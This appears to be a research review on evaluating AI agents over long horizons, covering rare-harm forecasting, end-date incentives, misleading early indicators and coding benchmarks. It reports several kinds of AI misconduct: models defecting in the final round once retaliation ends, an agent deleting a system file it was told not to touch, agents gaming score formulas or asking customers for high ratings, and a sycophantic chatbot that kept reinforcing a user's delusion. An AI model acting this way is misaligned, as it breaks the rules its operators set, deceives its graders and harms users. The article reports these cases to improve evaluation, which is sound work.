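Evaluators can do the same calculation before they start. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, which covers an infection of deer, defines a survey's "minimum detectable prevalence" as the infection rate at which it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For an agent evaluation, the same chance of detecting a harm requires about 3/(*pFs*) runs, where *p* is the share of runs in which the harm occurs, *F* is the share of those harms that show in time, and *s* is the share of those that the grader notices. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, *F* is 50% and *s* is 80%, the evaluation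 needs about 7,500 runs.

The engineers can estimate *s* by inserting known harms into saved databases and counting how many the grader reports. *F* is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the harm takes to appear. The shop's records of returned payments would give a reasonable figure for closed cards, but no records exist for a harm nobody has thought of.

### Forecasting harms too rare to see

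A harm that is too rare to appear in a few hundred test cases may still happen often after release. If it occurs in one case in 10,000, a test of 300 cases has a 3% chance of revealing it, but a shop that handles 100,000 cases a year should expect about ten a year.

A method from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, uses information that a plain count of failures ignores. An evaluator usually records whether a query produced the bad behavior, but each query also has some probability of producing it, which repeated sampling can estimate. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behavior is

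1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probabilities in a larger set of queries. They found that the magnitude of the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −3 to −2, so its magnitude shrinks by one third. Shrinking it by one third twice more gives −1.33 and −0.89, which puts the forecast at 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

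Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings in one set of tests, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. The researchers fitted the trend to only the ten highest values, so a few unusual queries could change it considerably. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators.

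The method would require more computation for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular output directly, without generating many replies. For a harm that depends on a long series of actions, evaluators would have to repeat whole episodes. The method also can't make up for a short observation window, because evaluators must be able to recognize the behavior when it happens.

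### How an end date changes conduct

A short evaluation window misses harms that appear after it ends, and it can also encourage them. Suppose an agent manages a machine, and maintenance costs $10 now and saves $3 a week. Maintenance loses $1 over three weeks, but gains $2 over four weeks and $146 over a year. An agent scored over three weeks therefore gets the best score by skipping maintenance.

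Running the test for a year doesn't remove this incentive, since an agent still gains from neglect in the last three weeks. Similarly, unsold stock adds nothing to the final score in Vending-Bench 2, so an agent has a reason to stop restocking near the end of the year.

Researchers have studied such effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple game in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1. The jump lands it in a trap, where it loses 1 at every later step. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, the best strategy is to wait and jump on the last step. The agent then scores 1, but it would have scored −9 if the game had continued for ten more steps.

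They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover as much distance as possible. When they included the remaining time in the robot's input, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall, which they call a "photo finish". Someone who looked only at the distance would rate this robot highly, although it couldn't have continued.

An approaching deadline can also make risk worthwhile. In another of their games, a driver stuck in a queue of cars can wait, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash. A driver who needs one more place and has ten turns left will almost certainly get there by waiting, while overtaking on every turn would succeed only about 89% of the time. On the last turn, overtaking raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%.

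Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time remains if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only for the trainers' convenience, they recommend adding an estimate of the final state's future value to the reward, instead of treating the future as worth nothing. With this correction, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

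Evaluators could use the same correction in a score. In the maintenance example, a three-week score could add 3 for each further week the owner expects to use the machine. But someone has to estimate that value, and an agent that knows the formula might make the machine look well maintained without maintaining it.

### Evidence from repeated games

An agent trained with a time limit has learned from the limit's effects. A language model may never have trained on the benchmark, but it can read in the prompt when the test will end. Games with a known last round show how this information might affect the model.

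In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Affonso used, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but in a repeated game a player may cooperate to keep the other's cooperation. That reason disappears in the last round. If both players expect defection in the last round, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

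People don't follow this argument all the way. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel re-analyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Participants cooperated more in longer games, but in most versions of the earlier experiments, last-round cooperation was near zero or soon fell to a low level. Participants learned to cooperate until late in the game and then defect, and they first defected earlier as they gained experience. Although these participants were people, developers who repeatedly tune an agent on runs of the same length might see a similar shift toward earlier defection.

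Affonso tested 25 language models in ten-round games and found large differences between them.

| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly 100% in round 1, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round | Below 3% |

An evaluator who stopped watching after round 9 would have considered Gemini 3 Pro fairly cooperative. The last round suggests that its cooperation depended on the other player's ability to retaliate. This matters outside the game because an agent at work will sometimes deal with a supplier or customer it will never meet again.

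Smaller models may not respond this way. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but didn't defect in the last round of a fixed-length game. Even smaller models behaved the same whether or not the game had a fixed end.

It also matters whether the agent knows when the test will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), games lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt didn't mention the length, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The paper's first version compared this behavior with the prediction for players who know which round is last, but the corrected version withdraws the comparison because the models never had that information.

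Evaluators can remove the known last round by ending each run at random. If the maintenance test has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each week, an agent can always expect ten more weeks on average, counting the current one. Maintenance then costs 10 and saves an average of 30, however long the run has already lasted. The drawback is that run lengths vary widely, with one run in ten ending after a single week and about a third lasting more than ten.

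Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether random endings increase cooperation. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* cites one study in which they did so in the prisoner's dilemma and another that found no significant difference. Evaluators can check the effect on their own agents by running the same task with a near end date, a distant one and a random one, and comparing what the agents do in the same week of each run.

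### When an early indicator misleads

Waiting for a later outcome slows an evaluation, so evaluators may prefer to use an early indicator instead, a measurement they can take soon. Medical researchers call it a surrogate.

Online platforms routinely use surrogates. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, studied 200 experiments at Netflix in which different users got different recommendation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict each change's average effect over 63 days. The prediction and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the changes that looked good after 14 days were significantly harmful over 63 days.

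That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also included the first 14 days. The early indicator identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the full results.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts agreed that effects rarely reverse over time, but that reversals are more common for changes to content quality, aggressive monetization and pricing. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait for some users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. When YouTube made "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less prominent, watch time was down 0.5% after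 three weeks but up after three months.

In medicine, reliance on misleading surrogates has led to deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials showed that it increased deaths. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a sepsis drug that improved recovery from shock at 72 hours but raised mortality. Surrogates can also make a good treatment look bad. *Getting It Right* describes a diabetes trial in which patients on intensive treatment at first had more small blood-vessel defects in the eye, but longer follow-up showed less vision loss.

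The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarizes them, and the table applies them to a refund desk that uses the ratings customers give after an hour to predict whether they will still have a problem after a month.

| Question | How the ratings could mislead |
|---|---|
| Could the agent's conduct cause harm without affecting the indicator? | It skips the card check, which customers can't see |
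| Could something else explain why the indicator and the outcome go together? | Simple cases get high ratings and rarely cause later problems, whatever the agent does |
| Could the conduct affect the indicator for different people from those whose outcome depends on it? | Friendlier messages raise ratings mainly among customers whose refunds would have arrived anyway |

An indicator can sometimes still be useful despite the first problem. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that if a treatment's direct harm is unrelated to the surrogate, improvements in the surrogate can still predict improvements in survival. If the harm grows in proportion to the benefit, improvements in the surrogate may predict no improvement in survival. The harm could grow this way for an agent that gets better ratings by promising faster refunds, because each promise that pleases a customer now may cause a complaint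 later.

A formal surrogate method also assumes that the indicator relates to the outcome in the same way in the new sample as in the old one (*The Proximal Surrogate Index*, 2026). This may be the hardest condition for agent evaluators to meet. The workshop experts warned that a short-term version of the outcome can perform poorly after radical changes to a product, and replacing an agent's model may be such a change. They also described "metric gaming". If a company finds that users who are active after seven days tend to stay, it might send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises the indicator without the same effect on retention. An agent trained on customer ratings might similarly learn to ask for five stars.

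Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, but that even a few such experiments can test whether an early indicator works. The refund shop could follow 200 randomly chosen customers for a month, check how well their early ratings predict later problems, and repeat this whenever it changes the model.

### Starting late, following up and watching after release

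Evaluators can also skip the wait by starting the agent in a late state, for example with a credit budget that is almost exhausted or a refund that has already come back. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BackBench, a benchmark of 50 tasks that begin after something has gone wrong, such as the exposure of personal data or the start of a malicious process, and require the agent to repair the damage.

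Starting a run late, in a bad situation, shows how an agent behaves there but not how often it would get there. If an agent handles half of these situations badly, the overall rate of bad outcomes is 5% if it reaches such a situation in one run in ten, and 0.05% if it does so in one run in 1,000. Evaluators need ordinary runs to estimate how often this happens. The invented starting state may also differ from the ones the agent would create. Judging the agent's repairs can be difficult too, since Li and colleagues found that people often disagreed about which of two recovery plans was better.

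Follow-up tasks work well when the damage already exists but nobody has used the damaged part. After the driver update in Xiong and colleagues' example, evaluators could ask the agent to use the graphics software again. If it failed, they would learn within minutes what the owner might otherwise discover weeks later. The coding benchmark SlopCodeBench uses a related design in which agents have to keep extending their own earlier code. However, evaluators have to guess which follow-up would expose the damage, and no follow-up can reveal a harm that depends on an outside event that hasn't happened yet, such as a bank returning a payment.

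A prediction from a partial trajectory can also serve as an early indicator. Xiong and colleagues trained a model to forecast where an agent's actions were leading and block the unsafe ones. On four safety benchmarks, the rate of successful attacks or unsafe outcomes averaged 7% with this model and 40% without a guard. The model was trained on simulated trajectories labeled by another model, so these results don't show how well it would predict delayed consequences in a real business.

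Monitoring after release covers far more cases than any test and includes the real payment processor, customers and competitors. Drug regulators rely on it to find rare side effects. In its guideline, the European Medicines Agency doesn't expect trials to characterize events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. It also notes that Japan could accept smaller trials partly because Japan required surveillance after approval.

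The disadvantage is that real people suffer the harms before anyone detects them. Suppose again that a harm affects one refund case in 10,000, and that one victim in five complains. A shop with 100,000 cases a year would have an 86% chance of receiving at least one complaint within the year, but it should expect ten victims in that time. That may be acceptable for a late refund, which the shop can still pay, but not for a leaked home address. For irreversible harms, the shop needs to test longer before release or restrict what the agent can do.

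Causes are also harder to identify through monitoring. Refunds sometimes fail when people handle them, so a complaint doesn't show that the agent was at fault. If the shop assigns a random share of cases to human clerks, it can compare their complaint rate with the agent's. A gradual release, starting with perhaps 1% of cases, would limit how many people are affected while the shop collects this evidence.

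Evaluators with a limited budget for long runs can use earlier warnings to decide where to spend it. The European Medicines Agency asks for a larger or longer study if animal data or related drugs suggest that harm may develop late. For an agent, the warning could be a delayed harm from an earlier version, or a short run in which it skipped a check and the consequences of skipping it would take weeks to appear.

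## What longer evaluations of agents have found

Several research groups have run evaluations long enough for slow failures to appear. Some gave agents a chain of connected tasks, and others gave them longer tasks or let a simulation continue after things had started to go wrong. Most of these studies found problems that a short test would have missed, although the causes are often less clear than the problems themselves.

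### Coding agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks grade an agent's patch once, so an agent can pass with code that makes the next change much harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier code, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at a problem's first checkpoint, then has to extend it to meet new requirements at each later one.

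One problem asks for a code search tool that at first only has to search Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version will have a lot to rewrite. The agent chooses the design, because the requirements describe only the program's outward behavior. It never sees the tests.

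None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints (29 of 196) under the strictest rule, which requires a program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two properties of the code that the tests ignore. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. Each function *f* gets a mass:

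mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%. If a developer split the large function into four more small ones, erosion would drop to zero.

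The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77% of attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, with nearly identical blocks of code handling seven settings.

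### The comparison with human code

To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each. They also tried an "anti-slop" prompt that told agents to avoid specific bad habits.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, latest version | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents, all checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.44 |
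| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop prompt | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the human code. But in the plain prompt, the researchers told agents to satisfy the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." When they asked for clean code in an anti-slop prompt, erosion in GPT-5.5's code fell below the human average. The gap is therefore partly a result of the instructions. The anti-slop prompt also banned oversized functions and long chains of conditions, which are close to what erosion measures, so the lower figure may overstate the improvement.

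Prompting did less to stop the decline. Agents with better prompts started from cleaner code, but its quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where the code improved from start to finish.

According to Orlanski and colleagues, erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint in agents' code as in the human repositories. That ratio is hard to interpret because an agent's checkpoint adds a major feature to a small program, while a human commit may change a few lines in a very large one. Comparing how often the code got worse is safer. Erosion rose in 53% of the human histories, compared with 77% for agents. The gap was smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human histories, compared with 75.5% for agents. The list of wasteful patterns also came partly from watching agents, so it may miss bad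 habits more common among people.

### Whether erosion makes later work harder

Erosion matters mainly if it makes later changes slower or more likely to fail. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether it does by correlating each measure with results at the next checkpoint.

| Measure at one checkpoint | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
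| Total lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint, and it predicted that checkpoint's cost less well than the program's line count did. If the correlations are ordinary linear ones, erosion accounted for about 3% of the variation in cost, compared with about 25% for line count.

The prompt experiment also suggests that cleaner code didn't make later work easier. If it had, agents with the anti-slop prompt should have done better at later checkpoints. Instead, their strict pass rate was 2.4 percentage points lower on average, and GPT-5.5's fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the tests, which would hide any benefit of cleaner code.

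The study therefore shows that agents' code changes in ways many engineers dislike, but not that those changes cause later failures. The problems may be too short for the damage to matter, since none has more than eight checkpoints. Agents may also cope with tangled code better than people do. A more direct test would be to time human maintainers making the same change to eroded and clean versions of the same program.

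### What the 14.8% includes

Under the strict rule, a single early mistake can count against an agent at many checkpoints. Suppose an agent breaks one feature at the second of five checkpoints, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly. Its strict score is 20%, but it would score 80% if each checkpoint were graded only on its new requirements. GPT-5.5 passed 14.8% of the checkpoints under the strict rule and 28.1% when graded only on new requirements. At 26 checkpoints, it met the new requirements but failed an earlier one.

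The strict score is the right one for an owner who needs the whole program to work. But it probably understates how well agents would do in a normal job, because the agent in SlopCodeBench never learns that a test failed. In a normal job, a user would report the broken feature and the agent could fix it.

Some failures may also be false, because agents have to infer unstated edge cases from the requirements, and a program that misses one fails the checkpoint. On the core tests alone, which cover behavior that the requirements state or show, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of checkpoints. The benchmark's designers reviewed every problem and judged it solvable in principle, but that is weaker evidence than a reference solution that passes all the tests. They also removed problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt, so the low scores partly reflect this selection.

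The average pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The core tests cover only new requirements, so the drop doesn't come from counting old mistakes again. The later requirements may be harder in themselves, or the agents' earlier code may have made them harder to meet. Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by giving some agents a well-written version of the earlier program at each checkpoint.

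Each checkpoint also starts with a fresh context, so the agent sees its old code but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. This keeps the test focused on the code by ruling out failures caused by an overly long conversation. But it may make the decline look worse than it would be for an agent that remembers why it chose a design.

The two-hour time limit probably had little effect on the best scores. Orlanski and colleagues apply it to each "run", which could mean a checkpoint or a whole problem. GLM 5.1's costs imply that it ran all 196 checkpoints, averaging 31 minutes per checkpoint and almost three hours per problem, so the limit must have applied to single checkpoints. GPT-5.5 averaged only six minutes per checkpoint. Kimi K2.6 averaged 27 minutes but seems to have run only about 180 checkpoints, and time-outs could explain some of the missing ones.

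### Newer models and other maintenance benchmarks

Newer models have hardly improved on the strict score. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, lists 34 runs, including these:

| Model | Effort setting | Strict pass rate | Core pass rate | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 |
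| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 67.9% | 0.79 |

GPT-6 Astra's best result is only three checkpoints ahead of GPT-5.5's, a gap that could easily be chance. GPT-6 Sol, which is much newer than GPT-5.5, has the highest erosion on the leaderboard. Astra and Opus 5.5 both wrote code with less erosion at the higher effort setting, but cost roughly three to four times as much. The leaderboard gives only average erosion, so it doesn't show whether newer models' code declines more slowly.

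Two other benchmarks follow software over time but start agents with code that people designed, so the agents don't have to build on their own early design choices. Orlanski and colleagues describe EvoClaw, which links agents' work across 98 milestones and found that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. SWE-CI takes its tasks from the histories of public repositories. Models may have seen the public histories during training. EvoClaw's results support the finding that agents struggle as work accumulates, but it grades work only as pass or fail, so the results can't show whether poor code is the reason.

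### Where longer tasks break down

In April 2026, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* reported an experiment that gradually lengthened tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers either added steps that no agent could skip or combined several short tasks into one. They ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks and collected over 3,100 trajectories.

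As tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very little lengthening for web agents, and later for agents working with databases and operating systems. In three of the four domains, the gap between the two models narrowed once both were failing most tasks. A very long test may therefore distinguish between two agents less well than a moderately long test.

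The researchers attribute the breakdown mainly to poor planning and forgotten instructions. One agent, for example, was told not to modify sensitive system files but later ran a script that deleted one, even though the instruction was still in its context. Anyone who stopped watching before then would have concluded that the agent respected the rule.

A constant error rate could also produce a steep drop in success as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, completes 60% of ten-step tasks but only 8% of fifty-step tasks. The paper notes that errors compound in this way, but its success curves don't separate compounding from a rising error rate.

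The combined tasks can show whether compounding errors alone explain why agents fail at longer tasks. An agent that completes each of three independent tasks 80% of the time should complete all three about 51% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that the length or the combination itself caused failures. The paper's introduction describes a robot agent that reliably moves one block but fails completely when a task requires three steps in a row. Compounding couldn't explain that, because even 95% reliability per step would give 86% success over three steps.

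The causes of failure are less certain than the drop in success. A model judge assigned the causes, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 failed trajectories, although agreement was high. They also give "3100+" as the total number of trajectories in one place and the number of failed ones in another, so it isn't clear how many failures the percentages describe.

### Stopping early and finishing damaged

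A single score may not distinguish between two ways a long run can go badly. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) separates them in a simulated 49-year career as a bricklayer. The agent is a small program trained by reinforcement learning, not a language model. Each year it divides its time among seven activities and decides how hard to work. The best-paid activity also wears out the bricklayer's knee fastest, and the agent can't observe the damage directly. If it does too little of that activity over five years, its career ends.

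Maass and Janzen first check whether the agent reaches the end of its career, at age 65. If it does, they compare its final condition score with the score from the best plan they could compute. The score starts at 1 and falls as the knee deteriorates.

| Training | Average age at exit | Typical final condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | Not comparable |
| Training that continued past the point of exit | 24.7 | Not comparable |
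| Division of time fixed in advance | 65 | 0.52 |
| Best computed plan | 65 | 0.79 |

The agents that left at 27 had little knee damage because they had hardly worked, so an evaluator who looked only at their condition would have rated them highly. After the researchers fixed the division of time, eight of the ten agents worked at full effort from the first year and ended in much worse condition than necessary. An evaluator who measured only career length would have missed this and considered the problem solved.

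The same pattern appeared in a simulated 20-season basketball career, although only four of ten agents followed the damaging path and the gap was smaller. Both simulations use the same software and assume that damage speeds up once the joint is worn. Without that assumption, the gap in final condition disappears, so the result may not apply to slower or steadier kinds of harm.

SlopCodeBench scores can mislead in a similar way. If an agent crashes partway through a problem, the checkpoints it misses count as failures, but its average erosion excludes them. Because erosion tends to rise at later checkpoints, an agent that crashes early can appear to write cleaner code than one that keeps going. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing agents only on checkpoints that all of them reached.

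The bricklayers' harmful choice was visible in their first simulated year. Evaluators who already knew that full effort at the start leads to damage could have identified the bad agents without running the other 48 years. But evaluators first needed the full career, or a reliable model of it, to learn that the choice was harmful. Training on longer careers didn't correct the choice. When the researchers tested agents over the full 49 years, those trained on 13-year careers ended in the same condition as those trained on 49-year careers.

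### Losing balance in simple tasks

Language models have also failed after a long stretch of good behavior. Vending-Bench showed this in a complicated business, where many things can go wrong at once. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used tasks so simple that a model only has to answer with one or two numbers. It ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times on each of four tasks, for 100 steps per run.

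In one task, the models had to keep a single quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and both usually did. In a harder version with two independent quantities, they often kept adding to one of them long after it had passed its target. A third task involves harvesting a resource that regrows, and a fourth rewards raising two totals evenly. The table shows when failures began in six runs that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published as examples.

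| Task | Model | Failure begins | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Step 6 | It put all its effort into one total |
| Two quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 8 | It overfilled one in bursts, then in growing amounts from step 31 |
| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 11 | It put all its effort into one total |
| Harvesting | GPT-4o mini | Step 34 | It repeated a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units |
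| Two quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | It overfilled one quantity |
| Two quantities | GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | It overfilled one quantity |

Three of these six failures began after step 30, so a 30-step test would have missed them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the examples to illustrate the failures and published no summary of when failures started across all runs, some of which had none. The table therefore shows that failures can start late, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

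The starting points also depend on what the evaluator looks for. In the last run, the quantity was already 48 units above its target at step 62, when only 10 were permitted. Pihlakas and Kuriakose marked step 67 because the model then began adding 5 units at almost every turn. A grader that checked the limit at each step would have flagged the run earlier.

These models weren't following the rewards they saw. In the run with growing amounts, GPT-4o mini added 310 units at step 96, and the quantity ended that step 10,027 above its target. By the task's formula, this meant a reward of 310 and a penalty of about 100,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that such failures look more like an optimizer pursuing one goal without limit than like random confusion.

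They also suggest a simpler cause, that the models may copy their own recent answers. The prompt contained every earlier move, although the tasks don't require that history. Evaluators could test this by showing the model only the current state. If the failures disappeared, copying would be the likely cause, and a change to the harness might fix it. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the onset figures shouldn't be applied to current agents.

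### Harms that build up over weeks of use

For someone who relies on a chatbot for advice, the relevant period may be weeks or months. *Position*, a 2026 paper on users' well-being, argues that developers train models on judgements people make right after reading a reply, when agreement and reassurance are most appealing. A model trained this way may please users while serving them badly. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper argues for a new kind of assistant and contains no experiment of its own.

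Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do. In a 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering models made users more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that users readily took personal advice from a model, but their well-being didn't improve.

The last result is closest to the outcome that matters, but it shows that a benefit was missing, not that harm grew over time. As the paper describes them, none of the three tracks how reliance changes from week to week. The evidence for a gradual decline comes mainly from individual cases. In one, a user went from a speculative late-night chat to days of continuous conversation, eating and sleeping less and less. The user asked for sanity checks, but the assistant kept reinforcing the story. Such cases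 show that serious harm can develop over several days, but not whether the person would have become unwell without the chatbot.

Single-session tests tend to miss such harm, so *Position* recommends using established questionnaires to measure later outcomes, such as regret and progress toward a person's goals. To tell whether the assistant caused a change, researchers would also need to randomly assign people to different assistants, because lonely or distressed people may choose to use an assistant more than others do.

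They would also have to follow up the people who quit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants become dependent, and half of those leave the study. Among the 950 who remain, the rate appears to be about 5% instead of 10%. As with the bricklayers, the participants who finish can look healthier than the whole group.

In 2025, Cheng and colleagues measured how often models endorse bad ideas in single replies. That rate could serve as an early indicator, but evaluators would still need longer studies to find out how much such endorsements harm people.

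### When a better grader was enough

Some flaws that sound like long-term problems are visible as soon as the agent finishes. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI, grades the same work by two standards. The basic standard leaves out design preferences. The "tasteful" standard adds a judge's rating and criteria specific to each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these results:

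| Model | Basic pass rate | Tasteful pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to last even though no model works longer. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a similar approach, in which more than 20 open-source maintainers defined what they would accept into their own projects. Both benchmarks assess finished code and do not test whether the next change fails.

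These judgements depend on the grader's idea of quality. In the original SlopCodeBench runs with the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion of all 15 models, yet it ranked last for taste in Ehrenberg's table. The two comparisons used different tasks and competing models, but the contrast suggests that neither measure should be treated as a general score for maintainability.

SlopCodeBench would have shown much of the gap between agents and people even without its later checkpoints. The agents' erosion averaged 0.68 and rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint. With about five checkpoints per problem, it must have started at roughly 0.62, already far above the human average of 0.34. The later checkpoints were needed to show that the code kept getting worse and that new features broke old ones.
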